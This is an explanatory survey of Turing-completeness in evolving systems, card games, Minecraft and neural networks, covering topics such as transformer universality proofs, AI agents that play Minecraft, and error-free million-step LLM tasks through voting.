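A system is adapted at a given moment if a short program can work out the state of its environment from the system's own state. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that if a system is adapted infinitely often and its adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, no program can calculate when those states occur.

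To see why, suppose a program could calculate the time of the *i*-th adapted state for any *i*. A fixed program could then take *i*, calculate the time, run the system until then and print the state. This describes the state with the fixed program as the structure and *i* as the data. For most values of *i*, the description is close to the shortest possible, because *i* has no shorter description. For these values, the state's sophistication is at most roughly the length of the fixed program. The adapted states keep returning to that level however long the system runs, so they can't show strong open-ended evolution.

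The theorem also holds for a version of logical depth that measures running time on a different scale, but Hernández-Orozco and colleagues have not proved it for Bennett's original measure. They conjecture that similar limits apply to every suitable measure, though Bennett's method for generating deep strings may conflict with this conjecture.

Undecidability is therefore necessary for strong open-ended evolution, but the theorem doesn't show that it is sufficient. Life is Turing-complete and some questions about it are undecidable, yet an empty Life grid stays empty forever.

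The argument also applies to Turing-complete systems. A program can calculate any computable system's state at step *t* by running the system for *t* steps, so the full sequence of states must keep returning to low sophistication.

Looking only at adapted states doesn't avoid this if the environment is computable too. A program could run every sufficiently short program on every state, a few steps at a time, and list the states from which one of those programs produces the environment. It might never establish that a particular state was not adapted, but it would find infinitely many that were. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that no program can do this for a system with strong open-ended evolution. A computable system in a computable environment therefore can't show strong open-ended evolution if every adapted state counts. Their only worked example is uncomputable, because running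 it would require solving the halting problem.

None of this contradicts Turney's results. Turney measured whether patterns kept getting better at a game for 50 generations, while the theorem concerns the complexity of an infinite sequence of states. A population could improve throughout Turney's experiment without meeting the theorem's stronger standard. The theorem would also apply to the whole of Model-T, including the Python program, not just the rule for the cells.

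### Finite worlds and whole histories

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) defines open-ended evolution for finite systems. An isolated row of *w* on-off cells with a fixed rule must start repeating within 2<sup>*w*</sup> steps. The paper therefore connects a row of cells, the "organism", to an environment that can change the organism's rule. The organism's evolution is open-ended if it lasts longer than 2<sup>*w*</sup> steps without repeating and no fixed rule of the same simple kind could have produced its sequence of states.

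They compared three ways of changing the rule, using organisms of three to seven cells. When the environment alone determined the rule, 42% of sampled three-cell organisms met the definition, but only 0.7% of seven-cell ones did. When the rule changed at random, the share fell from 7% of three-cell organisms to less than 0.001% of seven-cell ones. In the third method, the rule depended on the environment and on the organism's own state and current rule. About 1% of seven-cell organisms then met the definition when the environment was as wide as the organism, and 5% did when it was about two and a half times as wide.

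To count as "unbounded" here, a seven-cell organism needs to go only a little over 128 steps without repeating. With the third method and a seven-cell environment, the organism, its rule and the environment have 2<sup>22</sup> possible joint states, so the system must repeat within about four million steps. The system can't be Turing-complete because its memory is fixed.

Corominas-Murtra, Seoane and Solé (2016), in *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution*, divide the algorithmic complexity of the record of all a system's states so far by the number of steps. They require that this average never fall and eventually exceed every limit, and that each state be as closely related to the one before as other constraints allow. Life fails this test from any finite starting pattern, because a short program can reproduce the whole history by running the rule, so the average falls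 towards zero. A record that gains more coin tosses at each step than at the last would meet the conditions on the average.

López-Díaz and colleagues measure novelty instead of complexity. Their score is high when a system settles into a series of different long cycles and spends a long time in each. They tested rules on finite rings of cells. Rule 110, which is Turing-complete on an infinite row, scored lower than Rule 90, in which a cell turns on only when exactly one of its two neighbours is on. This was partly because Rule 110 took longer to return to an exact earlier state.

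The claim that Turing-complete environments allow unlimited complexity therefore means something different under each definition:

| What counts as open-ended evolution | What the claim amounts to |
|---|---|
| A steadily rising win rate (Turney) | The 13 Turing-complete rules allowed improvement for 50 generations, but so did 16 others |
| Ever higher algorithmic complexity | True but trivial, because a program that counts is enough |
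| Strong open-ended evolution (Hernández-Orozco and colleagues) | False for a computable system and environment if every adapted state counts |
| Outlasting an isolated finite system (Adams and colleagues) | Irrelevant, because finite systems that are not Turing-complete can qualify |
| Ever more complexity per step of history (Corominas-Murtra and colleagues) | False for a deterministic world with a finite starting description |
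| Repeated visits to different long cycles (López-Díaz and colleagues) | Not a claim about complexity, and a Turing-complete rule can score below a simpler one |

### What else evolution needs

Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, lists five requirements:

- Individuals must be robust enough to survive until they reproduce.
- The medium must allow a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions.
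- Individuals must be able to produce offspring more complex than themselves.
- Mutations must often lead to other viable individuals.
- Something must keep driving change, such as competitors that are also evolving.

Turing-completeness helps mainly with the second requirement, but only partly meets it, because Taylor wants organisms to be able to evolve new ways of sensing and affecting their surroundings as well as new computations. Von Neumann's self-copying machine can produce more complex offspring, but it can't repair itself and its neighbours can easily disrupt it, so Taylor doubts that such machines could evolve in practice. Model-T avoids these problems because the outside program copies the patterns safely, enlarges or merges them, and keeps them competing. This may be why the choice of rule made little difference once patterns could grow.

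Evolution may not need unlimited memory either. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, points out that a finite set of possibilities can be too large for evolution ever to exhaust. Even a 16-by-16 grid in Life has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible patterns.

Evolving a new kind of ability, such as flight in a population that could only walk, is harder. In nature, physics and chemistry already allowed flight, but organisms had to evolve ways to achieve it. A structure that evolved for one purpose can help by turning out to be useful for another, because physical parts have many properties. Parts in most simulated worlds have far fewer, so evolution has less to reuse.

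## Magic: The Gathering and Minecraft: games that contain computers

People have built computers inside the card game Magic: The Gathering and the building game Minecraft. People and AI systems also play both games, so we can check what a Turing-complete environment lets its players do.

### A Turing machine made of cards

In Magic, players cast spells and summon creatures, using decks they build from a pool of more than 20,000 different cards. *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) shows how to set up a game between two players, Alice and Bob, that runs Rogozhin's universal Turing machine with two states and 18 symbols.

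Each square of the tape is represented by a creature, whose type, such as Elf or Demon, represents the symbol on that square. The creature's toughness, a number that normally determines how much damage it can survive, indicates how far its square is from the one the machine is reading. The creature on the square being read has toughness 2, its neighbours have 3, the next two have 4, and so on. Creatures to the left are green and those to the right are white.

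The machine's rules come mainly from a card called Rotlung Reanimator, which creates a black Zombie with toughness 2 whenever a Cleric dies. Other cards let a player replace words in a card's text, so one Reanimator can be changed to create a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies. Since an Aetherborn represents symbol 1 and a Sliver represents symbol 18, this card carries out the rule "on reading symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left". The machine needs 36 such cards, one for each combination of state and symbol.

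A step in which the machine moves left works like this:

1. Alice casts a spell that lowers every creature's toughness by 2 for one turn. This kills the creature on the current square, and its death triggers the matching rule card, which creates a new white creature with toughness 2.
2. Alice casts a second spell which, together with another card, permanently raises the toughness of all white creatures by 2.
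3. Alice casts another spell, which permanently lowers the toughness of all creatures by 1.

The white creatures gain 1 overall, so the new creature goes from 2 to 3 and becomes the right-hand neighbour. The green creatures lose 1, so the nearest one on the left drops from 3 to 2, and the machine reads it next.

Each of the machine's two states has its own set of rule cards, and an effect called phasing switches the sets on and off in alternate turns. A step normally takes four of Alice's turns, so the same set is active for the next step. To change state, the machine skips a turn, so the other set is active instead. Special creatures mark the ends of the tape. When the machine reaches one, the cards add a blank square and move the marker outwards. Magic has no limit on the number of creatures, so the tape can keep growing.

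Neither player has any choices while the machine runs. Alice holds one card at a time, and another card forces her to cast it. Each spell then goes to the bottom of her deck, so the same spells recur in the same order. Bob has no cards to play, and neither player can attack. An earlier design by Churchill needed four players and failed if any of them declined an optional effect, so the new design uses only compulsory effects.

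When the machine's state stays the same, Alice casts an extra spell just before the one that lowers every creature's toughness by 1. The extra spell wins the game if she has a creature of every colour. Alice has no blue creature until the machine reaches its halting rule, which creates one. If the machine never halts, the forced moves continue forever, and Magic's rules make the game a draw. Alice therefore wins if and only if the program on the tape halts.

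### Judging a position

Because the halting problem is undecidable, no program can correctly determine the outcome of every such game, even though the players have no choices to make. Neither can a person who follows a fixed method, since a program could follow the same method. In chess, by contrast, a machine with enough time could follow every line of play to its end. Churchill and colleagues knew of no earlier proof that a game people really play was undecidable.

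Letting players make choices makes the problem even harder. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) modifies the design so that players put numbers of their choice on the tape, and the machine then searches for a solution to an equation containing those numbers. Even someone who could solve the halting problem could not always determine the best play in such games. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) reports that a newer card game is also Turing complete.

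Many positions are still easy to judge. If Alice is going to win, anyone can confirm it by playing until she does. If the program on the tape is a simple endless loop, a player can see that the game will be a draw.

The results also matter little for ordinary play. With the right opening hand, a legal 60-card deck can set up the whole machine on the first turn of a tournament game, but a player with all those cards available could instead turn a creature blue and win at once. In a normal game, a player only has to choose better moves than the opponent. Churchill and colleagues cite research from 2009 and 2012 on programs that choose Magic cards by Monte Carlo search, which plays out many random continuations and favours the moves that most often lead to a win. Such a program can play well without being able to judge every position.

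The machine gives the players no new abilities. Once it starts, it can run any program, but Alice and Bob can't change what it does or do anything else.

### Planning without a deadline

An agent can face undecidable questions even in a world with finitely many states. Suppose the agent's actions have partly random effects and it gets only incomplete information about the current state. It wants a plan that will reach a goal with more than 90% probability, however long that takes. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can determine in every case whether such a plan exists. In general, the problem remains undecidable even if the program is allowed a margin of error.

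This is true even though a program can search any finite set of states, because the agent doesn't know which state the world is in and has to plan using the probability of each one. Those probabilities can take infinitely many values as the agent collects more clues, so there is no finite list of situations to check.

A deadline makes the question decidable, because only finitely many plans fit within a given number of steps. Some problems without a deadline are also manageable: if every action has a positive cost and the agent must reach the goal with probability 1, a program can calculate the lowest average cost to any desired accuracy. The time needed grows doubly exponentially in the worst case, but the method has worked well on many test problems. As in Magic, an agent can often plan well even though no planner can handle every case.

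### Computers made of redstone

Minecraft is a three-dimensional world of cubic blocks that players can dig up, combine and place. A material called redstone carries signals. According to *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a signal in a line of redstone dust has a strength of up to 15 and loses 1 with every block. A repeater restores the signal to full strength, but it works in only one direction and adds a delay of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds.

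A redstone torch works as a NOT gate because it sends out a constant signal but turns off when the block it is attached to receives power. If two wires lead to the block, the torch stays lit only when both are off, which makes it a NOR gate. NOR gates are enough to build any logic circuit. For example, inverting two signals and feeding them into a NOR gate produces an output only when both original signals are on, so the combination acts as an AND gate. For memory, a player can connect two torches so that whichever is lit keeps the other off, so the pair stores one bit.

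Players have used these parts to build a word processor, an emulator of the Atari 2600 games console and a neural network that recognises handwritten digits (Grbic, Palm and colleagues, *EvoCraft*, 2020). Unlike the machine in Magic, a redstone computer can also sense and change its surroundings. Pressure plates and daylight detectors can supply its inputs, and its outputs can open doors or drive pistons that push blocks. Its control is still limited, since nothing can destroy the bedrock at the bottom of the world.

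Strictly speaking, Minecraft is not Turing-complete, because its map is finite. A standard world is about 60 million blocks long and wide and a few hundred blocks high, or roughly 10<sup>18</sup> blocks in total. A redstone computer, like a laptop, can therefore only approximate a universal machine. Redstone would be universal on an unlimited map that someone had already filled with memory circuits. In practice, builders hit other limits long before they reach the edge of the map.

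### A language model in Minecraft

In September 2025 a player known as sammyuri released a video of CraftGPT, a small language model that runs on redstone circuits. According to Tom's Hardware, the builder says it has 5,087,280 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a neural network's output. It has a vocabulary of 1,920 words and word fragments and can take only the 64 most recent ones in a text into account. The circuits occupy a space of 1,020 by 260 by 1,656 blocks, or about 439 million blocks. Most news reports gave that total, which includes any empty space inside the structure.

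The model could take more than ten years to reply at Minecraft's normal speed, according to *CraftGPT*, the page that accompanies it. Its builder, sammyuri, therefore recommends a server program that runs redstone much faster. In a statement quoted by GamesRadar+, sammyuri says the program speeds up the game about 40,000 times and a reply takes about two hours. This roughly matches the ten-year estimate, since 40,000 times two hours is about nine years. The computer running the server needs at least 32 gigabytes of memory just to load the model.

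The video shows the model at its best, and sammyuri warns that it tends to drift off topic, make grammatical mistakes or produce "garbage". According to PC Gamer, sammyuri chose the model's size because a "poor old laptop" could not handle a larger one.

Redstone can run a language model, but Minecraft contributed very little to making this one. One person designed the circuits over many months, and a Python program outside the game trained the model on simple English conversations. Training it with redstone would have taken far longer than producing a single reply.

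### Evolving machines from blocks

An automated search might discover machines that no person had designed. For this reason, Grbic and colleagues proposed studying open-ended evolution in Minecraft. In their view, most artificial worlds restrict what can appear in them, whereas Minecraft players have already built robots and computers from a limited set of simple parts. Their software, EvoCraft, lets a program outside the game place blocks and track what happens to them.

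In their first automated experiment, Grbic and colleagues evolved towers to reach a gold block ten blocks above, ten north and ten west of the base. They scored each of the 20 towers in the population by the distance from its nearest block to the gold block. A tower reached the gold block within 13 generations.

The second experiment was to evolve a machine that moves. Players had already designed a flying machine from seven blocks, plus one to start it. It uses pistons, slime blocks and blocks of redstone, and travels 17 blocks in ten seconds. Grbic and colleagues scored each evolved machine by how far its centre of mass moved in ten seconds. The best machines moved 0.2 blocks and then stopped.

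The difference probably comes from how well the score rewarded partial progress. Almost every block that brings a tower closer to the target improves its score, but a flying machine with one part missing may not move at all. Blind search is not much use either, because the flying machine fits in a space of 12 blocks, which can be filled in about 10<sup>14</sup> ways using only air and the machine's four kinds of block, counting the directions the pistons can point. But the experiment used a population of only ten and a simple search method, so a better method might succeed. Grbic and colleagues suggested methods that reward variety as well as performance.

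Etcheverry, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?*, tried something similar for a competition that followed EvoCraft. Their program kept looking for new kinds of variety as well as new patterns. But a cellular automaton outside the game grew the patterns, and Minecraft mainly displayed them. Etcheverry and colleagues described Minecraft's physics as "quite poor", since most blocks don't fall. They also asked how anyone could reward a search for building a computer processor. A half-finished processor may do nothing useful, so the search would rarely receive a reward for getting closer.

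### AI agents that play the game

AI agents have become good at playing Minecraft. DreamerV3, a system described in a 2025 paper, learned to collect diamonds by trial and error, without copying human players. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Two hobby projects had reported beating the dragon shortly before, but one gave its agent 37 ready-made Minecraft tools and the other used a fixed map with monsters turned off.

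The DeepMind agents started with nothing in a random world on the Easy setting. Their instructions included the goal but no strategy. They acted by writing short programs that made their characters walk, dig, craft or fight, and they shared notes and sent each other messages. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

To reach the dragon, the agents had to find an underground stronghold. Players can throw an object called an Eye of Ender, which flies towards the nearest stronghold. One agent threw two eyes from different places, measured their paths and calculated where the lines crossed, which was 43 metres from the room it was looking for. Later, the dragon kept recovering its health, and after about 21 hours an agent worked out that crystals on tall pillars were healing it. The team climbed up on stacks of dirt and destroyed all ten crystals.

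The agents ran on computers outside the game, so redstone's ability to run programs did not help them. They also relied on what the Gemini model had learned about Minecraft during training. The software connecting them to the game showed them things a human player could not see, such as blocks behind solid rock. Faldor and colleagues report only one run, so it is unclear how often the same team of agents would succeed.

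*EviCraft* (2026) found that agents did much better with full information about the part of the world loaded into the game than with only what they could perceive. Agents based on small, fast models reached diamonds in 76% to 94% of runs with full information and in 32% to 40% without it. Doubling the time available to one of these models raised its rate from 32% to 46%. A stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached diamonds in 72% of runs without full information, but only 12% of its runs went on to obtain obsidian, a hard rock that players need for later stages of the game.

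Larger teams don't necessarily do better. Tyson (2026) reports in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* that teams of 50 agents failed at that task because they got bogged down in bureaucracy.

### Can agents build computers there?

There appears to be no published case of an AI agent building a working computer in Minecraft unaided. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested whether agents could build much simpler redstone circuits. The agents had to make a set of lamps light up in a required pattern at the press of a button. In some tasks all the lamps had to light at once, and in others they had to light in sequence with exact delays. The five kinds of task each had five levels of difficulty, and an agent could test its circuit up to 50 times.

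Harder levels required new knowledge as well as more parts. Simple wiring may be enough for four lamps, but eight need a more compact branching layout. With 64 lamps, the wires are so long that the signal fades, and the agent has to add repeaters. Each repeater delays the signal, so the agent must also balance the delays to make the lamps light together.

Zhou and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 or earlier, all using the same coding software. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in only 26% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 52.5% when the researchers told it what to investigate, such as which way signals flow, without giving it the answer. The rate reached 64% when a second agent also ran careful experiments and recorded the results in a set format. Even with all this help, no model completed a task at the highest level.

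The hints helped so much because the agents often didn't realise what they didn't know. Some circuits looked correct but did not work because the agent had misunderstood how wires connect. In one attempt at a 32-lamp circuit, the agent installed repeaters backwards and cut off the signal to 24 lamps. All of these parts were available from the start, and the agents could have tested any of them in the game. Newer models may do considerably better, but a general-purpose computer needs far more parts than these circuits, and a mistake in any one part can stop it from working.

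## Neural networks: what they can represent and what they learn

The Gemini model behind the agents that beat Minecraft's dragon is a neural network. People usually train a network's adjustable numbers, or weights, by gradient descent rather than choosing them by hand. A program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors on some examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces those errors, and repeats. Researchers have proved that several kinds of network are Turing-complete. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

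### A tape stored in the digits of a number

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a fixed set of internal values at each step. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons can simulate any Turing machine. Because the network can't add neurons as the machine's tape grows, it stores the tape in the digits of its internal values.

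*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) describes the method. The tape becomes two stacks, as in Rendell's machine in Life, and each stack is stored as a number between 0 and 1. The number is written in base 4, with the digit 3 for the symbol 1 and the digit 1 for the symbol 0, so the stack 100110 becomes 0.311331. To read the top symbol of a stack *x*, the network calculates 4*x* − 2, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. If the first digit is 3, then 4*x* is at least 3 and the result is 1. If the first digit is 1, then 4*x* is less than 2 and the result is 0. To add a symbol, the network divides *x* by 4 and adds ¾ for a 1 or ¼ for a 0.

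Each symbol takes two binary digits, so a stack of 1,000 symbols needs a number accurate to 2,000 binary digits. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number is accurate to 53, enough for 26 symbols. The proof therefore still needs unlimited memory, but the memory is in the precision of the numbers instead of on a tape.

### Transformers and intermediate steps

Most current language models are transformers. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mechanism called attention compares each position in a text with others and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

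Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers are Turing-complete by using the output as a log of a Turing machine's run. Each entry records the machine's state and the symbol it is reading. The transformer uses these to compute the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. It then uses attention to calculate the machine's position on the tape and find its last visit there. The symbol the machine wrote on that visit must still be on the square, so the transformer copies it into the next entry.

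This requires unlimited precision to keep track of positions. With fixed precision, the transformer has only finitely many position labels, and its output depends only on the proportion of each labelled symbol. It can't do tasks that depend on exact counts, such as checking whether a text contains an even number of *a*'s.

The log also has to be as long as the computation. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) examined how a transformer's power depends on the number of intermediate steps it writes before answering. A transformer that answers immediately does a fixed number of rounds of parallel work, however long the input is. For an input of *n* tokens, a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of *n* adds little power, while a number proportional to *n* lets it solve more problems that have to be worked through in order. If the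 number of steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes. With no limit on steps, they can simulate any Turing machine.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a long list of rearrangements. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) discusses this kind of problem. Researchers widely believe that no fixed number of rounds of parallel work can give the final order for lists of every length. A transformer that writes down the new order after each rearrangement only has to apply one rearrangement at a time, which is easy.

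### Stronger proofs

Earlier proofs relied on an idealised form of attention that gives all its weight to the best matches. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that transformers with softmax attention are also universal when they use intermediate steps.

This transformer simulates a counter machine, which stores whole numbers and can only add to them, subtract from them and compare them with zero. Counter machines are Turing-complete, and softmax attention suits them because it is good at counting tokens. To check whether the number of *a*'s is even, for example, the transformer writes markers one at a time until twice the number of markers is at least the number of *a*'s. With six *a*'s, it stops at three markers and accepts because the two numbers are equal.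 With five *a*'s, it also stops at three markers, but it rejects because six is greater than five.

The method in the proof is impractical for general inputs, where the order of the symbols matters. The transformer first has to pad the input with dummy tokens until its total length, written in binary, encodes the positions of a particular letter. For an input of 50 letters, this takes more than 2<sup>51</sup> tokens, or about two quadrillion.

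*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) takes a more direct approach, running a transformer in a loop so that each pass carries out one step of a Turing machine. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that suitable weights exist for every Turing machine.

### One model or a series of larger ones

Every deployed model has a fixed precision and a context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, point out that most universality proofs assume that the window, the precision or both grow with the length of the input. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), for instance, keeps the precision fixed but needs a window that grows with the memory the computation uses. Such proofs describe a series of ever larger models, none of which is Turing-complete on its own.

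What one fixed model can compute depends on how the surrounding software handles text that doesn't fit in the window. Cui and colleagues compare several methods:

| How the software handles long texts | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| It replaces older text with a short summary | Only what a machine with a fixed number of states can compute |
| At each step, it removes the first token and adds one new token at the end | The same as a Turing machine whose tape is proportional to the length of the input |
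| It does the same but can add two tokens at a time | Anything computable |
| It lets the model read and write an external memory | Anything computable |

A model that drops one token for each token it adds can't perform universal computation, because its text never gets longer. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) lets the model add two tokens at a step, so the text can grow. A system that relies on short summaries can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical, because such a summary can't preserve every detail of a long string.

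Several coding assistants summarise long conversations, but they can also run programs. Cui and colleagues note that any system that can run Python code is Turing-complete, whatever model it contains. We therefore can't infer anything about the model from the fact that the system is Turing-complete.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with intermediate steps. Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem, because attention averages over the whole text. If one symbol in a text of *n* tokens changes, the numbers that determine the next token change by at most about a constant times (ln *n*)<sup>*L*−1</sup>/*n*, where *L* is the number of layers. In a long enough sum, changing one digit hardly affects these numbers, although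 it changes the correct answer. This limit doesn't apply to Jiang and colleagues' transformer, because its attention becomes more selective as the text grows.

Qiao and colleagues also proved that transformers with fixed precision become Turing-complete when they run in a loop with an external memory. They tested the loop on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations, comparing it with having a language model solve the whole expression in a single response. In the loop, the model repeatedly chose an operation and calculated the result, and simple software put that result back into the expression. With 30 operations, the loop raised accuracy by 18 to 35 percentage points for the three models tested. With short expressions, it sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, because each extra call was another chance to make a mistake.

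### A language model as the control unit

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) showed that an existing language model could be part of a universal computer without any change to its weights. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory and used the two together to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

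The memory holds the tape and a short prompt for each state. At each step, a simple text-matching program inserts the current symbol into the prompt and sends it to the model. The model's response specifies what to write, which way to move and which prompt to use next. Schuurmans tried all 29 prompts that can occur and got the correct response every time. This proves that the system is universal if the memory is unlimited and the model always gives the same response to the same prompt.

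Some other models failed at this, and even this one could not reliably follow if-then-else instructions, so Schuurmans had to rewrite them in a simpler form. A table with 29 entries could replace the model, so the result depends much more on the memory and the loop than on anything the model learned.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) describes a single transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt and an unlimited context window. But its authors chose the weights themselves, and caution that training may not produce one that works this way.

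### What training found in 2022

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks using strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols to see what they had learned. A network that had learned the correct general method would also succeed on the longer strings.

Delétang and colleagues took their tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies problems by the kind of memory they require. Problems at the lowest level need only a fixed number of states. Those at the next level need a stack, where only the top item is accessible, and those above that need a tape of limited length. Turing machines, with their unlimited tapes, are at the top. The researchers tested transformers, ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks designed to retain information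 for longer. They also gave some recurrent networks a separate stack or tape.

The table shows the best accuracy of each type on longer strings for three of the tasks. Random guessing would score 50% on each. A network passed a task if it scored at least 90%.

| Type of network | Odd or even number of 1s | Reversing a string | Writing a string twice | Tasks passed, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
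| Recurrent | 100% | 62% | 50% | 4 |
| LSTM | 100% | 61% | 58% | 5 |
| Transformer | 52% | 62% | 53% | 2 |
| Recurrent with a stack | 100% | 100% | 53% | 7 |
| Recurrent with a tape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11 |

Recurrent networks and transformers are both universal in theory, but neither learned to reverse a long string. More training data did not help on some tasks, even when the network fitted its training examples perfectly. Delétang and colleagues suspected that transformers failed because longer strings contained positions that did not occur in training.

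But these transformers had to answer without writing intermediate steps, so the main experiment did not test the kind of transformer that the universality proofs describe. Delétang and colleagues acknowledged that suitable weights might exist even where training had not found them.

Later experiments had much better results. Jiang and colleagues trained small transformers with intermediate steps on strings of up to 100 symbols. The tasks included recognising prime numbers and checking multiplication. When a string of identical symbols represented each number, accuracy stayed above 99% on strings of up to 300 symbols. When the numbers were in binary, accuracy was 100%, provided the transformer used a suitable position encoding. Without it, the transformers got 95% of prime-number examples right at the training lengths but only 0.4% at lengths of 101 to 200.

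Transformers can therefore learn general methods that the 2022 networks missed, but the researchers gave them a lot of help. They designed a counter machine for each task and chose the position encoding to suit the theory. Their theorem about learning also assumes an idealised training process with access to the correct intermediate steps.

### Finding a hidden parity rule

Training can fail even when a small network could do the task and the input has a fixed length. Suppose each example is a string of 50 random bits with a label. The label is 1 if a secret, fixed subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s. The network must learn this rule from the examples.

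A network with one layer of 50 simple units can represent any such rule. It adds up the bits in the chosen positions to get a total *s*, then calculates

r(*s*) − 2r(*s* − 1) + 2r(*s* − 2) − 2r(*s* − 3) + …

where r replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 0 for even totals and 1 for odd ones. For *s* = 3, for instance, it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1.

Gradient descent has great difficulty finding these weights because a nearly correct rule is no more accurate than a very wrong one. A guess that includes one extra position labels exactly half of all strings correctly, which is no better than chance, so the errors don't guide the search towards the right subset. There are 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) possible subsets, and the part of the gradient that depends on which one is correct accounts, on average, for at most about one part in 2<sup>50</sup> of the gradient's squared size.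 Random variation between examples would hide this signal unless the program averaged over roughly 10<sup>15</sup> examples.

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the rule almost immediately. Each position has an unknown value, 1 if it belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't, and each example gives an equation for whether the sum of the unknowns where the string has a 1 is odd or even. For example, with three positions, the string 110 might have label 1, 011 label 1 and 111 label 0. The first and third strings differ only in the last position, and their labels differ, so the last position belongs to the subset. The second string then rules out the middle position, so the first string's label means that the first position belongs. With 50 positions, 50 independent examples are enough, and about 52 random ones will usually include them. The calculation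 takes roughly 100,000 single-bit operations.

The function and the data are the same in both cases, so the obstacle is the learning method. An agent that could write and run an elimination program would succeed where gradient descent on the labels fails. The function is also much easier to learn if each example shows the running result after every bit, because each step then depends only on the previous result and one new bit. The recurrent networks of Delétang and colleagues also had an easier parity task, because every position counted and the training included very short strings.

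Elimination, however, relies on correct labels. If one label in ten is wrong, a set of 50 examples is free of errors only about once in 200 tries. For much longer strings, error-free sets become so rare that elimination fails, and nobody knows a fast method that works.

### A million steps without an error

A universality proof assumes that the machine carries out every step correctly. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors that it can't correct, has about a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of getting all 1,000 steps of a computation right. For a million steps, the chance is less than one in 10<sup>434</sup>.

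In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) overcame this problem in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never rest on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves.

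A separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, produced each move. The model received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. Its input left out the rest of the history, so a long record could not cause mistakes.

The system also asked for several answers at each step and accepted the first one to get three votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong answer, the chance that it wins by *k* votes is

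*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

With *p* = 0.999, a lead of two votes would give the system about a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error. A lead of three raises the chance to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task with many more steps needs only a few more votes per step.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but some steps were unusually difficult for the model. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, so they discarded those before voting. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong. One step still took 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

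Engineering can therefore greatly increase the number of steps a given model can carry out. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, so the model didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test whether models could follow a known method reliably. A short conventional program could produce the same moves with far less computation.

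Voting also doesn't help a model that usually gets a step wrong. If the correct answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of success to about 23%. A long task therefore has to be divided into steps the model can already do, and finding those steps may be the hardest part. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had models work out how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising results.

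## Coding agents that rewrite their own programs

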